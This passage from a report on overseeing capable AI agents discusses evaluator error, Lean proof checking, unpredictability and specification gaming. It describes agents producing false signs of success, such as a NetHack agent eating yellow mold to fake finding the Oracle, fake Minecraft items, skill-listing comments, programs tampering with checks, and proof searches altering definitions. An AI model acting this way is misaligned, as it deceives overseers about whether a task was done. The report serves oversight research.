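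Signs learned from familiar work can therefore remain useful for much new work, so it is false that they become worthless as soon as a solution is new, as a strong version of the second step claims. However, the test used ordinary papers, which nobody had written to score well with the model. Tong and colleagues then used the model's judgments to reward another model for proposing research ideas, and under that kind of training, selection starts to favour ideas that the first model overrates. The trained model's ideas scored better than the original model's, but language models did the scoring and nobody carried the ideas out.

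Early citation counts are also biased against novel papers. The World Economic Forum (2016) describes a study of 773,311 articles from 2001, in which the novel papers, about 11% of the total, often attracted few citations for a long time. An evaluator trained on early citations could learn to underrate such papers.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

An idea can look better before it is tested than after. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured this for ideas from humans and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In an earlier study, experts had judged the AI's ideas to be more novel and more exciting than the humans' ideas. In the new study, 43 experts each received one randomly assigned idea, with 19 ideas coming from humans and 24 from the AI. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and then wrote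 short papers. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points, significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. They ended slightly below the human scores, but with so few projects this difference could be due to chance.

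The first reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Later reviewers could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

One AI idea excited a reviewer because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The expert who carried it out replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for lacking human ratings. A researcher who proposes such a study usually knows what it requires, so the proposal is a fair sign of serious planning. A language model can propose the same study without having worked out whether anyone could carry it out. Experts made this kind of substitution in six of the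 AI projects, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those projects.

The calculation above does not fully explain these results. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random instead of picking the highest scorers, so selection by the first reviewers cannot account for the drop. Those reviewers seem to have overrated the AI ideas on average, whereas the calculation assumes errors that average zero. The overrating may come from earlier selection, since developers train language models to produce text that people rate highly.

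The study covered only new ways of prompting language models, a familiar type of project in that field, so it did not test transformational ideas. Current models are much more capable than the one it used, so the gap may have changed. The study does show that experts can misjudge ideas from an unfamiliar source, even in their own field.

### When checking is easier than finding

One objection to the first step of the argument is that many problems, including the cap set problem, are hard to solve but easy to check. An exact check does not depend on signs learned from earlier solutions, so the evaluator makes no error and the winning solution's score equals its value, however strange the solution is. Programs that check formal proofs have the same advantage in mathematics.

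The objection holds when someone can state the purpose completely and the checker works as intended. It does not apply to requirements missing from the check, such as a limit on the strain on the tokamak's coils, or to programs that tamper with the check, as some of FunSearch's did.

How easy a solution is to check also depends on who checks it. Amateurs could see through a Go strategy that fooled KataGo, so a second evaluator can be very useful if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. A different design doesn't guarantee this. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on another type of network, and it had the same weakness as KataGo, which they suspect both programs acquired through self-play. The adversary trained against KataGo, though weaker than an amateur, also won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs without further training. A language model used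 as a second reviewer has other weaknesses. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews by language models focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do.

### Measuring the outcome instead of judging the method

An overseer can also run a solution and see what happens. Doctors can learn from a trial that a drug works without knowing how it works. This is also an objection to the first step, because the overseer can rely on a measured result instead of the learned signs. Si and colleagues' study supports the objection, since the AI ideas lost their advantage once reviewers could see results.

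The main difficulty is the time it takes to test each idea. Trying 1,000 research ideas at 103 hours each would take about 50 years of full-time work. A search that generates thousands of candidates therefore needs a quick way to score them and decide which ones to test, but selecting by score can again favor candidates whose scores are too high.

Even a few careful measurements help a great deal, though. In the example with an error of 2, the highest-scoring candidate had a true quality of about 1.4. If the overseer instead measures the true quality of the ten highest scorers and picks the best, its quality is about 2.6 on average, nearly as good as the 2.9 from an evaluator with an error of only 0.5. Testing ten research ideas like those in the study would take roughly 1,000 hours.

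Judging a solution by its measured results works only if the measurements capture what matters. Measurements of the tokamak controller's two-second run would have shown a success, but the physicists would have had to risk the machine to measure the long-term damage. Overseers still have to judge the method when harms are slow, rare or irreversible.

### Good solutions that evaluators reject

Evaluators can also score a good novel solution too low, as happened when some players took Move 37 for a mistake. One could therefore object that unfamiliar solutions are hard to judge, but that evaluators don't tend to score them too high, as the third and fourth steps require them to.

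Research on grant proposals gives this idea some support. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores rose with novelty at first, but highly novel proposals scored lower. They think reviewers misread ideas from outside the accepted approach, although they could not rule out that very novel projects have worse prospects. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017) argues that organisations prefer to fund projects of intermediate novelty because too much novelty is difficult to appreciate. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reviews other evidence, including a study of a Swiss funding programme in which scientists with more novel work received lower ratings and fewer grants.

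Reviewers may also look harder for weaknesses than for strengths. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* argues that reviewers give extra weight to negative information when they evaluate novel projects, partly because scientists associate criticism with expertise. In *The fate of novel ideas* (2024), Wayne Johnson says mixed reviews also make creative ideas seem less valuable, because people take the disagreement as a sign of risk.

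Journals seem to behave differently. Teplitskiy and colleagues studied more than 27,000 submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, and rated manuscripts as more novel when they cited more unusual combinations of journals. Manuscripts in the most novel fifth had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than those in the least novel fifth, against an average rate of 32%. Highly conventional manuscripts had an even larger advantage of 19.9 points. Manuscripts that were both, with a few unusual combinations among many ordinary ones, generally did best. The data left out many rejected manuscripts, and unusual references are only a rough measure of novelty, so the result may not apply to work that breaks with a field's accepted approach.

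Teplitskiy and colleagues favour an explanation from a model by Gross and Bergstrom. By definition, reviewers initially doubt a surprising idea. A finished paper has results that can change their minds, but a grant proposal does not. Reviewers with no prejudice against novelty could therefore mark a novel idea down as a proposal and welcome it as a paper.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. Scores differed by about 1.1 points on a 10-point scale between the closest and the most distant proposals. They suggest that experts notice more of a proposal's problems. If so, evaluators can be too generous to proposals outside their expertise, even though they can also be too harsh on ideas that are new to the whole field.

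The selection effect persists even when evaluators tend to mark novel work down. Suppose an evaluator with an error of 2 also subtracts 2 points from every unfamiliar candidate. A typical one then scores 2 points below its value, but the best of 1,000 still scores about 5.2 and is still worth about 1.4. The evidence from grants concerns proposals that people wrote one at a time, so it is a better guide to the typical candidate than to the winner of a large search. An overseer can therefore be too sceptical of colleagues' novel ideas while trusting an optimiser's highest-scoring output too much.

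Scepticism gives some protection when familiar and unfamiliar candidates compete. In the mixed pool above, one of the ten unfamiliar candidates wins about 42% of the time, and the same 2-point penalty would reduce that to about 6%. But the penalty lowers the scores of good and bad unfamiliar candidates alike, so the search would also pass over most of its discoveries. An overseer who can run a few careful tests would do better to drop the penalty and reserve some of the tests for the highest-scoring unfamiliar candidates.

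## Checking results that nobody expected

A careful test of an unfamiliar solution can tell an overseer one thing they need to know and leave others unresolved. They may want to know whether the result is correct, whether it answers the question they meant to ask, why it works, and what follows from it. In Lausanne, the stable plasma showed that the controller worked, but not how it worked or what it would do to the machine.

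Mathematics in 2026 is about the best case an overseer could hope for, because a program can check many proofs exactly, however strange they are. Even there, no single check covers everything:

| Check | Is it correct? | Does it answer the intended question? | Why does it work? | What follows from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof checker accepts the formal proof | Yes, for the formal statement | No | No | No |
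| A specialist compares the formal statement with the original question | No | Yes | No | No |
| A person works through the argument and explains it | Usually | Often | Yes | Partly |
| Experts apply the result to a particular case | No | No | No | Yes, for that case |

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The withdrawn share, 0.4%, is a minimum for the error rate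 because it includes only errors found within a day.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. None of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use the program. A full Lean check would have exposed the sign error, because a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the one before it.

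One of the proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find a fast way to do it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages quoted by her husband, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, she says that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code in this field is a way of writing an answer as a long, redundant string, so that a quick test of a few positions can show whether the string is written properly. Moshkovitz wrote that the new code was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" that specialists already had.

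She also complained that the paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied despite known impossibility results. A specialist would normally treat that as a warning sign. Yet Aaronson was "pretty sure" the proof was right because it came with a Lean certificate. People appeared to have understood hardly any of the released proofs. Experts could therefore be confident in the result before they knew why it was true, which is unusual in mathematics.

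### What Lean verifies

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A Lean file contains a statement and its proof, both written in code. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), explains that a small trusted program called the kernel checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the proof itself. A person, a search algorithm or a language model can write the proof, and the kernel rejects it if any step breaks the rules.

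Until recently, formalizing a proof took too much labour to be a routine check. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. Hales contrasts this with Anthropic's September 2026 formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that AI wrote in 11 days. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic models in November came with 17.4 million lines. At that size, even running the check takes some effort. When Anthropic asked the blogger behind Xena to look at its Fermat code, the blogger's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

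The kernel is a program, so it can have faults. Xena mentions a soundness bug in Lean, the kind of fault that could let it accept a false proof. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers it more likely that someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, and Lean then verifies a different theorem from the one intended.

### Someone still has to read the statement

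Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. This version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement, so the missing proof would reveal the error. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone defines a kind of curve so strictly that no curve qualifies. Every claim about all such curves is then true, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it.

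A specialist can usually spot such mistakes in a short statement, but some statements are very long. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library just to state the problem. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that its statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post says that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and suggests that the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

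That argument is stronger than it sounds, because a classification is a claim that a list is complete. A careless definition that dropped a group from the list would probably make the statement false, and so impossible to prove. But the argument is weaker if one system writes both the definitions and the proof. A search rewarded for finishing a proof can succeed by changing the definitions, and it would then select the errors that make the theorem easier to prove.

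OpenAI's release shows a simpler mismatch. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38, or 13%, for which the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary of the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers who assumed that every theorem with Lean code had been checked would have been wrong about these.

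*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that lists each condition of a formal theorem beside the assumption it represents in the paper, and marks any condition the paper leaves unstated. An author can then check that the theorem matches the paper's claim without reading the Lean proofs. The tool's developers tried it on their own papers. In one, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two, neither of them a main result, that nobody could repair without giving up the claim.

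Errors in definitions could also spread, because people build new theorems on old ones. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. They think rushing would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

### A correct theorem with an unchecked argument

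Even if the formal statement is exactly right, the formal proof may take a different route from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. The written proof factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. This is wrong, as one can see at *x* = 0, where the product is −1 but *p*(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model quietly used the correct one, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the argument that the user had asked the model to translate was still wrong.

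Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof, announced in September, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One step in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, which is a weaker result, and uses a slightly different calculation. They argue that the Lean code establishes the theorem but that the paper still needs ordinary peer review, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

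How much this matters depends on how someone uses the proof. Someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up can rely on the Lean code, provided that the theorem is stated correctly in it, but a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound in another problem is relying on something that Lean has not checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible ambiguous text, so it does not rule out success with ordinary papers. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) introduces PISTIS, a system that attempts faithful translation of proofs from Euclid's geometry, a much more elementary subject than fluid dynamics. PISTIS splits the written proof into segments and formalizes them, instead of searching for any proof that reaches the conclusion.

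### Asking authors to explain their results

STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has begun to require evidence that authors understand what they submit. AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important problems without understanding them, as STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* puts it, and the organisers worry about speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own work. For the 2027 conference they introduced five rules as experiments:

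- Each author can submit at most five papers.
- Submissions carry their authors' names.
- All submissions are public.
- Every paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, and the organisers expect them to disclose how they did.

STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that all listed authors must be human and are responsible for the submission. The video lasts 20 to 30 minutes and covers the main ideas, the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides, but a visible human author must give the talk. The video cannot correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

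The conference may therefore reject a correct and important theorem because its authors can't explain it. This rule is defensible for a meeting meant partly to help researchers learn from one another, and the authors can still publish it elsewhere, but it would be a bad rule for deciding whether a theorem is true.

The video is a rather weak test of understanding, because someone could rehearse a talk that a language model had planned, and nobody asks questions in the recording. Live questioning would work better but would take a lot of time. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Just watching every video once would take between 555 and 833 hours, or up to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members.

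Better writing would help too. Gasarch says most of the OpenAI papers were hard to read, even for experts. His co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Gasarch expects people to understand the proofs and write enlightening accounts of them, but thinks this will take time.

### What a checked proof left open in cryptography

On 30 November Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography that one of its internal models had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and some lattice problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, has based its main new encryption standards on these problems. The Record reported that the proofs had been checked with Lean, a proof checker. Banks and messaging services still had to find out whether their encryption was safe.

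The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, gives the number of steps for a fixed number of components as roughly

*n*^(*c* × log₂ *n*)

where *n* is the size of each component and *c* is a constant that this kind of theorem leaves unspecified. The standards use *n* = 256. If *c* were 1, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, a number that large organisations can already manage on ordinary computers. If *c* were 20, it would take 2¹²⁸⁰, which is hopeless. Suppose that the best older attack takes 2ⁿ steps, so 2²⁵⁶ for the standards. With *c* = 20, the new attack would be faster only for some *n* above 2,048. These values of *c* are invented, but the theorem would be equally true with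 either.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore had to estimate how many operations the attack would need against the real standards. It found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions, so the new attack is vastly slower than the old ones. The group used AI models to help optimise the attack and make this estimate. It also points out that the theorem describes what happens as *n* grows, while the standards keep *n* fixed and reach higher security by adding components.

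Other experts agreed about the current situation. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys is the greater risk. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether this will make the standards easier to break. It recommends choosing the highest security level that each application can support and combining systems based on different mathematics. Ryan expects it to take weeks or months to work out what the attack means for the standards. Lean cannot shorten this work much, because it consists of estimating the resources that attacks require and guessing what other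 researchers will find.

In another case that same week, outsiders could not check the results at all. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, believes that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, which leaves everyone else to work from fragments. There may be good reasons to keep a working attack secret, but the public then has to trust the agencies' judgment of its consequences without seeing the result.

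### Teaching people what AlphaZero knows

An overseer who can learn what an agent has found needs less help with the next result of the same kind. Sometimes reading is enough, as it was for FunSearch's short programs. A neural network that plays chess has no similarly readable form, so in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

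The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, the long list of numbers it computes for each position. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones, and looked for directions that separated the two groups. This produced many candidates, some of which were useless or already familiar to people.

Two filters removed most of those concepts. The researchers first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They then counted a concept as new if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. This test measures novelty as distance from a reference set of human games.

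In the human study, four top grandmasters solved puzzles based on the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the final set than on the first. The researchers did not put the concepts into words, so the players had to work them out from the moves.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. The experiment had only four players and a modest number of puzzles for each, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. It also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and a player can learn to predict a move without understanding why it is good.

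The first filter discarded concepts that a weaker program could not learn, so an overseer can conclude from the study that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many. The rest could include the ones that an overseer would find hardest to judge.

Professional Go players improved after they gained access to superhuman programs. Go provides a much larger sample, but it shows less about which ideas the players learned. Mathematics may soon provide another test. Over the next year or two, specialists will either understand the new code in the Unique Games proof well enough to use it on other problems, or keep citing a theorem they cannot explain. A follow-up to the chess study could give one group an agent's solutions and another the same amount of ordinary practice, then ask everyone to give and explain their answers.

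### Fields without a proof checker

Most of the agents in this report control machines, design molecules or write software, and nobody can prove mathematically that their solutions are good. Overseers in these fields rely mainly on replication, simulation and staged trials.

Replication means obtaining the result again, ideally with different people and equipment. It is good at exposing flukes and mistakes in a single experiment, but it misses any fault that all the attempts share. A second run of the evolved radio on the same bench would probably have produced the same signal, while a run in a room without computers would have exposed the problem at once. Replication also doesn't establish what caused a result or what follows from it. Other biologists can confirm that the repeats Claude noticed are present in the virus's DNA, but that would not tell them what the enzyme system does.

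Simulation lets an overseer test a solution under thousands of conditions with little effort, including some that would be dangerous in reality. It can't reveal problems that depend on something the simulator leaves out, and a second simulator helps only if its builders made different simplifications. Simulation also makes it easier than a real trial to find out why a solution works, because the overseer can switch off one part of the simulated world at a time and see when the solution fails.

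A staged trial uses the solution on a small scale first and expands if nothing goes wrong. It is the only one of these methods that tests the solution under real conditions, but its early stages are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose a new drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000. A first trial with 20 patients has a 2% chance of including such a case, and a second with 300 has a 26% chance. Even a third with 3,000 patients has a 5% chance of missing the harm. A two-year trial of any size will miss harms that take ten years to appear.

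Trials can also measure the wrong thing, just as a formal statement can be faulty. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial counted deaths, more patients had died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

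## Whether overseers can anticipate what an agent will find

Overseers can run a trial or check a proof only after an agent has found a solution. If they knew beforehand what it might find, they could prepare the right test, ask the right expert, or remove a dangerous option. In Lausanne, one question about the coils would probably have been enough. A well-known and sound argument shows that overseers cannot fully predict what a more capable agent will find, but it rules out only full prediction.

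### Copying a stronger player

In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A programmer who could have predicted every move Deep Blue would make could have played those moves against Kasparov and done just as well. None of its programmers could play chess at that level, so none of them could have predicted all its moves.

Vingean unpredictability is the inability to predict the exact actions of an agent more capable than oneself in a domain. It is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes the editor's rejection letter: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

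Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play and to people predicting without a machine's help. A reader objects on that page that someone could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its calculations on paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

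Overseers of modern agents can run a copy of the agent in a chosen situation and see what it does. This doesn't help before training, when there is no agent to copy, and after training it shows only what the agent does in the situations they think to try.

The argument is also consistent with a much weaker player predicting most of a stronger player's moves. Suppose a good amateur can predict 80% of a program's moves. The chance of predicting all 40 moves of a game is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.01%. On average the amateur gets eight moves wrong, which is enough to lose.

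### Outcomes, simple games and weaker agents

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win. As they grew more confident in its strength, they could be surer of the result but less sure of the next move. *Belief in Intelligence* compares this to a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know, where you cannot predict the individual turns but expect to arrive.

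Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show that this confidence does not come from predicting single moves. An observer gives each of Deep Blue's possible moves a probability, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs. Suppose the observer gives a certain sacrifice a 2% chance. The move carries 5.6 bits of surprise whichever program plays it, but the observer should conclude that Deep Blue has probably seen something good, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered.

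An unexpected action by a strong optimiser is therefore evidence that the action scores well. In chess that is enough, because the only goal is to win. The researchers who trained the CoastRunners agent could also have correctly predicted a high score, but the boat did not finish the race.

Some domains are too simple for a stronger player to surprise anyone. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that this holds only while the agent has no options outside the game. Its example is a program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is far-fetched, but an evolutionary search with little or no intelligence did turn a circuit board into a radio.

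The argument has another limit, as that search illustrates, because an agent can be less capable than its overseers and still surprise them by searching where they do not look. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. Surprise is therefore poor evidence that an agent is smarter than its overseers, and overseers of weak agents need to plan for surprises too.

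### Options that nobody thought of

An agent is cognitively uncontainable for an observer if it has options the observer did not think of. This depends on the domain as well as the agent. Arbital gives the example of a chess beginner, who cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but can be confident that the program will not overturn the board.

In the strong form, the agent has options that the observer would not recognise as solutions in advance, even after seeing them described. A definition on LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives the example of asking someone from the 10th century how people in the 20th century might cool their houses. They could suggest building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even if they drew an exact blueprint of one, they wouldn't expect it to work until someone explained how pressure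 affects temperature and how electricity drives a compressor. In some domains, such as tic-tac-toe, no agent can be strongly uncontainable.

The two forms call for different precautions. If an agent is uncontainable only in the ordinary sense, overseers can ask to see its plan and judge it. The physicists in Lausanne had not thought of the coil strategy, but they saw what was wrong with it once they knew about it. If the agent is strongly uncontainable, overseers also have to learn the missing facts or test the result. The 10th-century observer could feel that the room was cool, but would have no reason to ask whether the refrigerant might leak.

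Krenn's ten-dimensional quantum state came close to the strong form, because he had the complete design and still needed several days of discussion to see why it worked. But the technique he was missing was already known, and he could ask Zeilinger, whereas nobody could have helped the 10th-century observer.

### Four things to anticipate

Whether overseers can anticipate an agent depends on what they are trying to predict:

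| Object of the prediction | Example | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | Where will AlphaGo play its next stone? | Poor without running a copy |
| The kind of strategy | Will the boat circle to collect points? | Fair for kinds that people already know |
| The outcome | Will the score rise, and will the result serve its purpose? | Good for the score, worse for the purpose |
| The limits of what is possible | Can a robot move forward without using its feet? | Poor where nobody has tested the supposed limit |

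Overseers rarely need to know an agent's exact actions in advance. The tokamak controller set its voltages 10,000 times a second, so even a perfect forecast of them would have been unreadable. The physicists only needed to know that the controller might rely on certain coils. Predicting a strategy like this is often most useful, because overseers can test for it.

Mistakes about what is possible can do the most damage, because people do not test for what they consider impossible. Krenn thought nine dimensions was the maximum, and the physicists in Lausanne thought no controller could hold their plasma for two seconds.

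### The walker that did not use its feet

Batra and colleagues' humanoid robot is a clear case of a mistaken limit. When they removed the rule that ends an attempt if the torso drops too low, the robot slid along on its hips. The rule saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot might walk perfectly for ten seconds, then fall and thrash about until the attempt ended, and the penalties for wasted energy would count against the good steps at the start.

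The researchers told Dharna and colleagues that they had mistakenly thought a foot-contact time of 0 was unreachable, because it would mean that the foot never touched the ground.

Their reasoning was correct for a robot that has to stay upright, but they still believed the conclusion after removing the height rule that supported it. Overseers who relax a constraint could avoid this mistake by listing the conclusions they had drawn from it.

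The humanoid result also had a precedent. In a 2015 study, the MAP-Elites algorithm found that a six-legged robot could flip onto its back and move quickly without its feet touching the ground. Lehman and colleagues included that story in their 2018 collection, and the humanoid experiment came several years later in the same line of research. Its designers did not foresee the result, but someone who remembered the six-legged robot might well have predicted that the humanoid would use its hips.

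### The hallucinated Oracle

A more worrying case comes from the dungeon game *NetHack*. Researchers led by Martin Klissarov built a reward model from a language model's judgments of what counts as progress in the game, then used it to train an agent. They tested the agent on finding a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Getting there normally requires an agent to fight, manage its supplies and plan its route, and earlier methods had often failed at the task.

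The new agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, which nobody had achieved before. But when the researchers looked at what it was doing, they found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating yellow mold makes the character hallucinate, so every monster looks like a random other one at each step. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The program that scored the task checked only what appeared on the screen, so it recorded a success.

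The trick depends more on waiting than on luck. If the game chose among 400 kinds of monster with equal probability each turn, a monster that stayed beside the agent for 500 turns would have about a 71% chance of looking like the Oracle at least once (1 − 0.9975⁵⁰⁰).

Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms tested in this environment had not found the exploit. They suspected that the language model's guidance had made their agent explore more deeply and encounter rarer features of the game. If they are right, finding no exploits with weaker agents is weak evidence that a stronger agent will find none in the same environment. An overseer who tested the new agent only for already known exploits would have approved it.

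Overseers still had two chances to anticipate the problem. An expert asked beforehand to guess the success rate would presumably have named a figure far below 40%, and a score that far above expectations is a reason to watch the agent play before accepting the result. Hallucination is also a well-known feature of *NetHack*, so an experienced player could probably have explained what might make the game show an Oracle that isn't there, but only if someone thought to ask.

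### Exploits that recur

The same kinds of exploit recur with different algorithms, sometimes decades apart. Dharna and colleagues describe several examples, including a 2021 *NetHack* competition in which many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of pursuing the goal of the game. The CoastRunners agent did much the same with its reappearing targets.

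In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained agents to play *Minecraft*, a game in which players build tools from materials they gather. If an agent clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory even though the agent had not made it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it.

In another case, a system called ACES used one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that listed many skills above simple, unrelated code. The second model copied those skills into its labels. The developers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

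| Kind of exploit | Documented cases |
|---|---|
| Collecting a reward that renews itself | Boat-race targets, StarCraft II shields, monsters on *NetHack*'s early levels |
| Producing the sign of success without the success | Robot hand in front of the camera, *Minecraft* items, hallucinated Oracle, false puzzle comments |
| Moving a body in a way the designer did not intend | Falling towers in the 1990s and later, upside-down six-legged robot, humanoid sliding on its hips |

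These exploits recur across very different algorithms, which suggests that they depend more on the task than on the learner. A checklist drawn from old cases should therefore be useful for new agents. Someone using one before the *NetHack* run, for instance, would have asked whether an agent could produce the sign of an Oracle without the Oracle being present.

Whether an agent finds an exploit also depends on what it has already learned. The *Minecraft* exploit did not appear when the researchers started from a model trained only on the first minutes of human games, in which players reliably make the basic tools. They think this is because the model could already earn the reward properly.

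The table also makes prediction look easier than it is, because it sorts the cases with hindsight into categories broad enough to cover many different behaviors. "The agent will produce a false sign of success" is a fair warning, but an overseer who read it would still not know to look for yellow mold. A checklist also cannot include a kind of exploit that nobody has seen.

### Counting successes before training

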